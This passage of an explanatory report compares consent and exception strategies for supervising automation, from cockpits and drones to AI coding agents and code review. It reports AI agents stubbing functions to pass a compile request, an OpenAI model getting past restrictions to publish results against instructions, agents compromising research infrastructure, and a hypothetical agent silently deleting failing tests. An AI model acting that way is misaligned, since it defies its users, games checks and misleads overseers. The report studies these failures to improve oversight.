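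A display can sometimes alert a pilot who isn't looking for anything in particular. Olson concluded that the feedback in this experiment was too poor to do this, so pilots who had not predicted a conflict had little to help them notice it. He and Sarter based this explanation on how the pilots performed and what the pilots said as they worked.

Time pressure made pilots significantly worse at detecting problems. The researchers also compared text and graphical clearances, but Olson's summary of the findings does not list display format among the factors that contributed to poor detection. The summary does list trust. Pilots with high trust in air traffic control missed more problems, perhaps because they checked its clearances less carefully. Surprisingly, pilots with low trust in automation also missed more. They may have used it less and so found it harder to predict, but the finding is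 only an association.

The experiment had no group working under management by exception, so it can't show that consent is the worse strategy. A pilot who reads a proposal and sees nothing wrong with it will approve it under consent and leave it alone under exception, so it goes ahead either way. Conflicts were also far more common than on real flights, and pilots who met one in every descent may have become more watchful than they would be after months of correct proposals.

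The results show that consent protects operators only against problems they can foresee when they approve. The earlier comparison assumed a single 50% chance of noticing a wrong proposal, but that could be an average of 90% for impossible altitudes and 10% for unexpected side effects. In that case, asking pilots to approve each clearance would prevent most impossible-altitude errors but almost no unexpected side effects. Listing the side effects in the proposal would help pilots more than asking them to confirm a second time.

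Olson recommended procedures that focus on catching errors while pilots are instructing the automation, because later monitoring so often fails. He also wanted them to give pilots enough time to do this. Under such procedures, a crew offered a new runway at short notice, as at Cali, might refuse it or ask for a longer route before approving anything.

### Air traffic controllers as managers of exceptions

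Under management by exception, an operator has to decide when a problem is serious enough to step in. Dekker and Woods explored this decision with the future incidents described earlier. The plan they were examining, free flight, would also have made pilots more responsible for keeping their distance from other aircraft.

The work was part of a larger NASA project. Smith, McCoy and colleagues (1996) report in *Human-Centered Technologies and Procedures for Future Air Traffic Management* that it involved 40 controllers, dispatchers, pilots and traffic managers. The group for the incident that Dekker and Woods describe in detail consisted of four controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher.

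Two streams of traffic were crossing when one aircraft began transmitting the code for a radio failure. Its altitude reports had also stopped. The last one gave 33,000 feet, but the pilots had just said they were starting to climb. The aircraft was heading for its airline's home base, so the pilots might continue there for repairs, or they might land at the nearest suitable airport. A rush-hour wave of other aircraft was on the way. The group discussed several ways to intervene, each weaker than the one before.

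| Proposal | Objection |
|---|---|
| Take control of all the incoming aircraft and keep them five miles apart | Controllers would face a "mad scramble", and the spacing might be twice what was needed |
| Have every aircraft announce its manoeuvres in advance | The messages would overwhelm a controller already handling an emergency |
| Take control of only the aircraft at the front of the wave | The aircraft behind could do anything, and controllers might steer others into their path |
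| Warn the incoming aircraft about the one with no radio | Nobody knew what it would do, so the warning would tell them little |

One controller then asked whether they had to do anything. Another suggested that the incoming pilots would have a better view of the silent aircraft on their collision avoidance displays. This was a weak reason not to act, since the failure might also have affected the equipment those displays relied on.

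According to Dekker and Woods, the controllers had to decide when to intervene, how many aircraft to include and how much freedom to take away from each. These decisions constrain one another. Early on, nobody can tell which aircraft will be affected, so an intervention has to include many. This slows traffic, adds to the controllers' work and is hard to justify to pilots who see no problem. Later, controllers know which aircraft are in danger but have time to give detailed instructions to only a few, while the rest continue to choose their own routes in the same airspace.

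Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that controllers see 100 situations that could become dangerous in ten minutes, and 90 of them would resolve themselves. If the controllers always step in at ten minutes, they restrict traffic unnecessarily 90 times. If they wait until two minutes remain, perhaps only 12 situations still look dangerous, including all ten that really are. They then intervene unnecessarily only twice, but they have just two minutes to deal with each real danger. A designer deciding how early an alarm should sound would face the same tradeoff between false alarms and time to respond.

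Experience may not teach controllers the best time to step in. After a late intervention that nearly fails, they are likely to act sooner next time. But when they intervene early, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, so they can't tell whether the intervention was necessary. They may gradually wait longer again, until another narrow escape. Dekker and Woods based this pattern on conversations with practitioners and did not measure it.

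They also argued that neither training nor experience could remove the dilemma. The sessions could not test this, since the participants had only just learned the new rules. The project also focused on situations that would be especially difficult under the new system. The study therefore shows how management by exception can fail, but not how often it would or whether requiring controllers' consent would work better.

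Controllers in another of the project's sessions found an intermediate option. They thought it would be easier to tell aircraft as a group to avoid an area than to give each one a route. With more options like this, an exception manager could step in early without taking over completely.

### Direct comparisons with drones

Late intervention is less dangerous when a machine can safely stop and wait. A robot stuck in a tunnel can often stay there until its supervisor is free, whereas an airliner has to keep flying. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) describes four robots that explored underground for an hour in a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. After launching them by remote control, their single supervisor took manual control only five times, but the robots' developers called these interventions crucial to the team's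 performance.

One competition run cannot show whether another strategy would have worked better, but researchers have compared strategies using simulated drones. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment by Ruff and colleagues in which one person controlled several remotely operated vehicles while searching for targets. Management by consent had clear performance advantages over both manual control and management by exception.

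Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, discuss an earlier experiment with the same pattern and suggest why the middle option did best. Manual control gave operators no relief from the workload, while the most automated option did not keep them sufficiently involved. In their own study, each participant flew missions with four simulated drones that found and photographed soldiers. The participant had to make sure that each soldier was correctly marked as friendly, enemy or neutral, in four conditions:

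- **Manual:** the participant chose the category and confirmed it.
- **Advice:** the drone suggested a category, but the participant still had to select and confirm it.
- **Consent:** the drone selected the category, and the participant confirmed or changed it.
- **Veto:** the drone marked the target without waiting, and the participant could review and change the mark.

Participants performed better with consent and veto than with manual control or advice. They reported slightly more stress with veto than with consent.

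Advice and consent differed very little in practice. Both showed the participant the drone's answer, but consent also preselected it in the menu, so some of the improvement could have come from saving a step. Comparing consent with veto is a better test of whether an operator's silence should count as agreement, because the drone did the same work in both. But participants could correct a wrong mark afterwards, so the veto condition had no deadline like a countdown to a manoeuvre.

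The 41 participants in the analysis were 24 years old on average, and more than half had no experience with drones. The researchers had removed six others whose trust ratings, or number of photographs taken by hand (which they treated as a sign of distrust), were far from average. Removing them may have made the results less erratic, but a real workforce may also include people who trust a machine far too much or too little.

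### What happens as the number of drones grows

Management by consent becomes harder as one person supervises more machines. Suppose each drone makes a proposal every two minutes and the operator needs 15 seconds to check it. Four drones take up half of the operator's time, and eight take up all of it. With 12 drones, the operator can check only eight proposals every two minutes. The other four drones wait under management by consent and go ahead unchecked under management by exception.

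More frequent replanning by the machine adds to this load even if the number of drones stays the same. In another experiment that Porat and colleagues cite, people supervised a network of unmanned vehicles whose planner proposed new plans at three rates. Rapid replanning could cause high workload and make the system as a whole perform worse.

The number of drones one person can handle varies. Porat and colleagues found that an experienced operator could supervise up to 15 with moderate automation but control the missions and cameras of only three. In *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, participants managed three drones fairly well but found more than six challenging.

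Better displays can also make a large difference. Porat and colleagues had five experienced operators check the technical condition of five drones. With separate pages of figures and a paper checklist, each drone took five minutes. When the designers put all the pages on one screen and marked readings outside their normal range, the time fell to two minutes per drone, and operators noticed most faults within about five seconds. Doubling the number of drones to ten did not slow them down. The same operators tested each version, so practice may have helped. Performance improved without any change in who had to approve what, so an experiment that compares approval strategies needs to keep the display the same.

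*GURU* (2026), which proposes a system for supervising teams of aircraft, notes that US rules forbid a civilian from flying more than one small drone at a time without a waiver. In DARPA's CODE programme, a military project, a single commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, and some trials took place with communications offline.

When a drone loses its radio link, its operator can neither give consent nor send a veto, so the operator has to decide beforehand what the drone may do. In *GURU*, people set the mission's aims and limits, authorise some actions and handle exceptions, while the aircraft manage their own movements and avoid one another. This combines all three strategies. For example, an aircraft might avoid a collision on its own but need approval to leave its assigned area.

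Direct comparisons are harder to find in air traffic control and process control. The nuclear plant experiment described earlier is the closest from process control, but its published results rank conditions by how much the automation did, which does not isolate the effect of requiring permission.

### Authority that changes with workload

A machine could also ask for consent when the operator has time and act on its own when the operator is busy. Researchers call this adaptive automation, because the level of automation changes during the work. Similarly, the pilots Olson and Sarter surveyed were more willing to accept management by exception when they had a lot to do.

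People differ in how much work they can handle, so a system that switches at the same point for everyone will sometimes switch too early or too late. Porat and colleagues cite research by Wilson and Russell that found greater potential benefits when automation adapted to each operator than when it used a group average.

The operator's workload alone does not show whether the machine should have more authority. If ordinary traffic doubles, the machine's proposals may be as reliable as before, and letting it act could prevent harmful delays. But if the operator is busy because a sensor has failed, the same failure may make the proposals wrong. A system that measured only workload would give the machine more authority in both cases, so the system also needs to check whether the machine can handle the situation.

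Rebensky and colleagues cite research showing that people under a high workload may use automation even when they have little trust in it. When workload is high, an operator's failure to object is therefore weak evidence that the machine's action is acceptable.

Changes of authority can also confuse operators about who should act. Calhoun and colleagues gave people a drone simulation with two linked tasks, assigning sensors to vehicles and planning the vehicles' routes. Porat and colleagues report that people did better on both tasks when both had the same level of automation. This suggests that adjusting automation separately for each task can do more harm than good. But the experiment varied the level between tasks, so it does not show what happens when authority changes during a task.

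### Delegation by agreed plays

An operator can also choose how much to delegate by calling a "play", a plan that everyone has learned in advance, as in team sports. For example, an operator might send three drones to search an area and let them work out which goes where. The operator consents once, to a familiar pattern, and does not have to approve each turn.

Plays could help with the problem Olson and Sarter found, because operators can learn what a play normally does before they need it. They will help less if they have hidden side effects. A search play that also cancels an existing patrol could surprise its operator, just as the deleted altitude restrictions surprised pilots. Operators still need a way to act when no play fits the situation.

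Calhoun and colleagues tested an interface that let pilots switch between four kinds of control, from manual control to high-level plays. Porat and colleagues report that the approach was promising for one person supervising several drones. Participants wanted even more flexibility, including the ability to combine kinds of control within one task. This would let operators keep control of a difficult part and delegate the rest, but they would have to remember what they had delegated.

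The automation in *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations* grouped drones into teams so that participants could direct a team without managing each drone. This reduces the number of instructions and approvals, but a single wrong approval can affect the whole team.

### Advice that matches the operator's own methods

Operators may reject a correct proposal because they would have solved the problem differently. Two aircraft on a collision course can avoid each other if one climbs or turns, and a controller who usually turns aircraft may doubt a machine's recommendation to climb. In *Strategic Conformance*, Westin (2017) argues that such mismatches partly explain why air traffic controllers reject automated advice. He explored automation that takes into account how an individual controller solves problems.

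Advice matched to the controller could be easier to predict and quicker to check, which matters under time pressure. But a machine that copies a controller's methods may also miss what the controller misses. Research that Olson cites found a similar weakness in airline crews, because the two pilots tend to share the same understanding of the situation.

As with explanations, a test should measure how many wrong proposals people accept as well as how many right ones. It should include cases where the controller's usual method is wrong.

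### The comparisons that are missing

Olson and Sarter called the choice between consent and exception neglected in 1998. Researchers have studied it more since then, mostly with simulated drones, but it is still understudied for professionals who supervise machines that can cause serious harm. Feedback has been studied more systematically. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, by van de Merwe and colleagues, reviews 17 transparency experiments, including six in which people responded to a machine's proposals. In one, participants acting as air traffic controllers accepted or rejected the machine's solutions to traffic conflicts. These experiments help designers decide what a proposal should show, but transparency research does not settle what should happen if nobody answers.

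The most important missing experiment would test consent and exception with professional operators, using the same proposals, display and timing for both. It would include both goal and implementation conflicts, and measure how many errors operators catch as well as the harm from delays and from rejecting good proposals.

Researchers also need to compare different deadlines for a veto, since ten seconds and two minutes could produce very different results. They should test both reversible and irreversible actions. For adaptive systems, the experiment should make operators busy in two ways, with ordinary work and with a fault that also makes the machine's advice unreliable. Otherwise, a system could do well only because its proposals stayed correct whenever the operator was busy.

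Such experiments need many proposals if errors are as rare as they should be in practice. Suppose operators notice 40% of wrong proposals under consent and 70% under exception, as in one of the earlier calculations. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 42 wrong proposals under each strategy, assuming that each gives an independent result. If 2% of proposals are wrong, they would need 2,100 proposals per strategy, or 84 pilots across both strategies who each answer 50. If the true rates were 50% and 60%, they would need more than 19,000 proposals per strategy.

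Researchers can reduce the cost of an experiment by making errors more common, as Olson and Sarter did by including a conflict in every descent. But operators who see frequent errors have a reason to keep checking, so we learn less about how someone would act after approving 500 correct proposals in a row.

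## Approving and interrupting AI agents

Many software developers now use AI agents that ask for permission before they act. An AI agent is a language model that takes a series of actions with tools, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. An agent asked to fix a bug might read the code, change a file, run the tests and try again if they fail. The developer is the agent's operator because they are responsible for the result. A developer can easily answer 500 proposals in ordinary work, more than most pilots will ever answer in an experiment.

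*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) is an early account of why such agents would be hard to supervise. It lists twelve communication problems. Some concern what the agent needs to tell the user, some concern what the user needs to tell the agent, and others apply to both, such as how the user can check that the two are working from the same assumptions.

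Bansal and colleagues argued that users need an easy way to check how an agent has interpreted a goal, because stating the goal is not enough. In one of their examples, an agent fixing a bug might overlook a requirement to stay compatible with older versions, forget to update the tests, open a security hole or remove an unrelated feature. The last of these resembles the runway change that deletes altitude restrictions. Bansal and colleagues based their list on earlier research and their own experience of building agents, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often.

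### Three ways to run an agent

The common settings for an agent correspond roughly to the three automation management strategies.

| Setting | If the user does not respond | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | The agent waits | Consent |
| Run while the user watches | The agent continues unless the user interrupts | Exception |
| Run unattended | The agent continues, and nobody is there to interrupt | Full automation, in effect |

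Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, by default asked users before running a command or modifying a file. Users who tired of the prompts could turn them all off or confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer where it can do little damage. A sandbox limits what the agent can do instead of requiring the user to approve each action.

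The second and third rows of the table can be the same setting on the computer. An aircraft's designers decide whether its automation offers the pilot a veto, but the user of an agent can turn exception into full automation by leaving the room. Agents also do not usually count down before each action, so a user may interrupt too late to stop the action that worried them.

Users can also approve a plan for a whole task, much as a pilot activates a route. The agent describes what it intends to do and waits for the user to agree. It may then carry out many steps without asking again.

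Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced another arrangement, in which software decides on the user's behalf whether each of the agent's actions may go ahead, though the user is still responsible for the result. Anthropic did this because people who have to approve every command cannot start a large task and walk away. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that the company had made this the standard setting on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans in August 2026.

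### Where the cockpit comparison fails

Pilots give an autopilot numbers and modes, whereas people give an agent goals in ordinary language. At Strasbourg, "33" had two possible meanings. A request to "clean up this folder" has many more, and no panel display shows which one the agent is using. But ordinary language also lets the user explain things that a flight management computer can't accept, such as that a new runway is parallel to the old one.

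An agent's actions are also open-ended. The designers of a flight management computer could in principle list the side effects of each of its fixed functions, but nobody can make such a list for an agent, because it can write and run new programs. Bansal and colleagues add that the same request can lead to different actions on different occasions, partly because the model's output varies and partly because the agent changes its surroundings as it works. Pilots who understand a mode can expect it to keep working the same way, but someone who has watched an agent do a task correctly ten times can be less sure about the eleventh.

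Unlike the autopilot at Strasbourg, an agent can ask what the user meant. In principle, this removes one of the main limitations of cockpit automation, provided the agent recognises when it needs to ask.

Mistakes are also often easier to undo in software than in flight. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's agents and models, only 0.8% of nearly a million actions appeared irreversible. That is still about 8,000 actions, and the study relied on Anthropic's own model, Claude, to classify the actions.

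### When approval becomes a habit

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Even a perfectly attentive user would approve the same share if 97% of the commands were harmless and useful, so the approval rate alone does not show that users have stopped reading the prompts.

The website Hyrax, summarising Anthropic's results, reports that human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands in a test, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session but about 5% after answering 50 or more prompts. The software that makes decisions in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its performance did not decline during a session.

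These figures come second-hand from a company that was promoting the alternative to manual approval. The comparison also depends on how many harmless commands the software blocks, since a program that blocked everything would catch every dangerous one. But the testers' low score fits with how Boeing 757 pilots consented to clearances they should have refused.

Users seem to give plans more attention than permission prompts. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of plans and 3% of permission prompts, and concludes that developers read plans carefully and click through prompts by reflex. The difference may have other causes. A plan contains more choices to disagree with, and it is easy to change because the work has not started. Some rejections may only be requests for a small revision. Users also have less reason to refuse a command that follows from a plan they have already accepted.

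Even so, plan approval makes better use of a user's time on a long task. Suppose a task takes 200 commands. A user who spends 20 seconds reviewing each one will need more than an hour, most of it for commands that are obviously fine. In ten minutes, they could read the plan and consider the decisions that shape the rest of the work.

A plan cannot cover what the agent will do if a step fails in a way nobody expected. The user has approved only what the plan describes, and the agent may now have to improvise. To keep that approval meaningful, the agent would have to check with the user before departing from the plan in a way that matters, which requires it to recognise which departures matter.

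### How experienced users supervise

Anthropic's usage study, published in February 2026, found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions switched to full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Claude Code still asked for approval by default at that time.

Experienced users also interrupted more often. Anthropic measured this by the turn, which lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes or asks a question, or the user stops it. People with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

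Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving individual actions to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. In cockpit terms, users move from management by consent to management by exception as they learn. That is plausible, because someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one and seldom needs to interrupt. Anthropic also suggests that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would need more correction, and that beginners may have used manual approval only because it was the default.

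The two averages may also describe different people. Some experienced users might approve everything automatically and rarely look, while others watch closely and interrupt often. People who disliked the agent may have quit well before 750 sessions, so those who remained could have been more trusting from the start. A higher interruption rate also does not show that users stopped the right actions.

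Most of this supervision is brief, unlike watching an aircraft for ten hours. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least about 25 minutes in early autumn 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. Anthropic thought a rapid increase in new users might explain the decline.

People seem to be less involved in more complex work. On the platform where other companies build agents with Anthropic's models, a person had some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on highly complex ones. Complex tasks have more steps, so approving each one is less practical. Claude estimated these figures and sometimes found human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower.

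### Questions from the agent

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic thinks this suggests the model has some ability to recognise its own uncertainty, but accepts that the model may ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong time. Features such as plan approval could also affect how often it stops.

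When the agent stopped, it was to present a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and to clarify a vague or incomplete request in another 13%. Usually only the user can decide these things. The agent also stopped to gather test results or diagnostic information (21%), request missing passwords or access (12%), or get approval for an action (11%).

Users' reasons for interrupting suggest what the agent failed to ask or report. The most common reason, given for 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or correct the agent. Some of these interruptions might have been avoided if the agent had asked first. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A progress report could help with some of those, because a user who sees no output for ten minutes cannot tell a long test from a frozen program. Only 5% of interruptions were to change the requirements.

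Usage data cannot show whether an agent's questions improved the work. Testing that takes an experiment in which two groups of people give an agent the same unclear tasks, but the agent may ask questions in only one group. The experiment would have to measure the users' time as well as the quality of the result, since an agent could avoid nearly every misunderstanding by asking about everything.

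The timing of an agent's questions matters most when the agent runs unattended. If it reaches an ambiguous instruction ten minutes after the user has gone to bed, it can either guess or do nothing until morning. An agent that looks for likely ambiguities before it starts can get the answers while the user is still there.

### Porting Bun in eleven days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a project far too large for one person to approve step by step. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. It had more than half a million lines of code in the programming language Zig, and memory errors kept causing leaks and crashes. Rust, another programming language, prevents many of these errors automatically. In May 2026, Sumner used Claude agents to translate the whole program into Rust in 11 days. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025,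 and he used an Anthropic model that had not yet been released to the public.

Over the 11 days, Sumner ran about 50 workflows, each repeating a particular job, such as translating files or fixing failed tests. At the peak, four ran at once with 16 agents each. If each of those 64 agents had asked him for approval once a minute, he would have had less than a second per request.

Instead, he put much of his effort into the instructions. He spent about three hours discussing the translation with Claude before any agent wrote code, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth fixed them. The reviewing agents generally saw the code changes but not the reasoning of the agent that wrote them.

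Within about two minutes of Sumner starting on the rest, agents sharing the same files had begun to use commands that interfered with one another's unfinished work. He had the workflow's instructions changed to forbid those commands. Later, he asked the agents to get all the program's components to compile, meaning that the computer could turn them into a program it could run. Some agents did this by replacing difficult functions with placeholders, which satisfied the wording of his request but defeated its purpose. A reply of "roger that" would not have revealed that the agents had misunderstood the request.

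The agents had also begun writing long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any code that needed a paragraph to explain why its workaround was acceptable, and the problem stopped within hours. This one edit applied to every agent in the workflow and to the code they would write from then on. To choose it, he had to recognise a pattern across many agents' output and work out which part of the instructions to change.

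The project therefore fits the idea that each exchange with powerful automation has to convey more. Yet Sumner also avoided much communication because Bun, unlike most projects, already had thorough tests that precisely defined the right result. The tests made more than a million checks and did not depend on the language Bun was written in, so he could use them to see whether the new version behaved like the old one without any agent having to explain its code. Before accepting the translation, he confirmed that the tests were actually running.

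Bun's developers list 19 known faults that the translation introduced and the tests missed, all of which they have since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but works differently. In one case, a necessary step ended up inside a debugging check that Rust leaves out of the finished program, so the feature worked during development but failed for users.

Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to do the work by hand, but nobody ran that comparison. One success is also little evidence of how often projects like this fail. The account is most useful for its detail about where a single supervisor focused his attention.

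### A company that could not review everything

Most companies do not have a million checks to rely on, so they ask developers to review one another's work. A developer submits a change as a pull request, which normally becomes part of the program only after a colleague approves it. This is a form of management by consent. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to code review at a software company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output of pull requests with AI.

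The company eventually met the target. By April 2026, it was labelling about 90% of new pull requests as AI-authored. The total number of new pull requests was 3.1 times what it had been in early 2025, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times. The table applies the study's percentages to an initial volume of 100 pull requests, so the later figures are approximate.

| | Before | April 2026 |
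|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by anyone | 11 | 99 |

People did more reviews in total, including more with comments, but the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while approving roughly twice as many as before without comment. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

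Software took over much of the checking. The share of pull requests that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, and late in the study the company began approving some changes automatically. The company did not reverse more changes after accepting them, though we might have expected it to if AI-written code still needed as much human attention as before. He and colleagues also found no sign that developers were fixing AI-written code unusually often in the two weeks after acceptance.

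This is some of the best evidence that people can supervise agents less closely without immediate harm, but He and colleagues note that their measures could miss defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain. Their results rule out a sudden collapse in quality but not a slow decline. The company was also unusually well placed to benefit from AI, because it had many new projects and no spending limit on the tools.

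Human review remained a bottleneck where it still happened. After the company set its target, AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance than others of similar size by the same developer. They did not go through more rounds of revision, so the delay probably came more from reviewing than from extra corrections. However, He and colleagues could not rule out that the AI-authored changes were simply more complicated.

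### A model that did not stop

A person who reviews finished work can catch a mistake only if the agent has not already acted on it elsewhere. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that published its results without permission. OpenAI was testing a model that could work for very long periods, and told it to post the results of one task only to the company's internal Slack channels. The task came from a public benchmark whose instructions told participants to submit results on a public website. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and got past technical restrictions to do so.

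OpenAI quickly withdrew its submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own submissions.

When earlier models met such restrictions, they usually stopped and returned to the user. They may have stopped only because they were less persistent, but stopping let the user know that something was blocking the task. The newer model kept going, so the user lost that signal. An autopilot that corrects for a fuel leak similarly hides the leak from the crew.

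Better communication would not have fully solved the problem. The user's instruction was clear, and the model acted against it. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs. Training them to remember helped, but OpenAI did not say that forgetting caused this incident. The model could have exposed the conflict between the two sets of instructions by asking the user a question, but this would have helped only if it had treated the answer as binding.

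OpenAI also concluded that approving individual actions was not enough, because a series of steps that each look acceptable can lead to something the user would have refused. It added software that monitors the work as a whole, pauses the session if the agent seems to be crossing a limit, and alerts the user, who decides whether to continue. It also made the agent's past actions easier to inspect. In a replay of earlier problem cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted behaviour, and OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be minor.

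On 20 July 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since restoring access several weeks earlier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that on the same day the company temporarily shut down a model-training service after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Neither account connects the two events, and they may have involved different models and safeguards. But several weeks without an observed serious failure are weak evidence that a monitoring system will catch a rare one.

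### Fewer interventions or fuller ones

Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's most challenging tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This fits the expectation that better models need less supervision, and Anthropic thinks models can already handle more autonomy than users give them. But its staff may also have become better at giving instructions, which would reduce interventions even with the same model.

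At OpenAI, AI agents' success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose from January to July 2026. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI concluded that agents still need significant steering, especially on complex work.

A researcher may intervene because they have had a better idea, even when the agent is not failing. A little under half of these tasks succeeded with no intervention. The figure covers only successful tasks, so it does not show whether intervening made success more likely. OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the results.

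Counting interventions cannot settle the disagreement, because a person who intervenes less often may need to know more each time, as in the earlier comparison of hand flying with a programmed route. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work, or about 25 hours per eight-hour day. A researcher who steps in once during those 25 hours has far more to catch up on than one who corrects an agent every few minutes.

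How much supervision better models need depends largely on whether people give them the same tasks or larger ones. If the tasks stay the same, supervision could shrink until an agent needs as little attention as an elevator. But OpenAI's researchers have been delegating increasingly long and high-level tasks, and Claude Code's longest turns got longer during late 2025. If that continues, users may intervene less often per hour of agent work but need to understand more each time. This is an inference, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic measured how much users had to know when they intervened. Sumner's account is the most detailed illustration of it.

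Suppose an agent works on a program overnight, then reports that it has finished and that all the tests pass. The report may be true but omit that the agent deleted two tests it could not pass and changed how the program stores dates. The developer needs to know about both changes before accepting the work. An agent's stated reasoning does not always reflect why it acted, so the developer also needs evidence to check it against, such as a list of the changed files and the results of tests that the agent could not alter.
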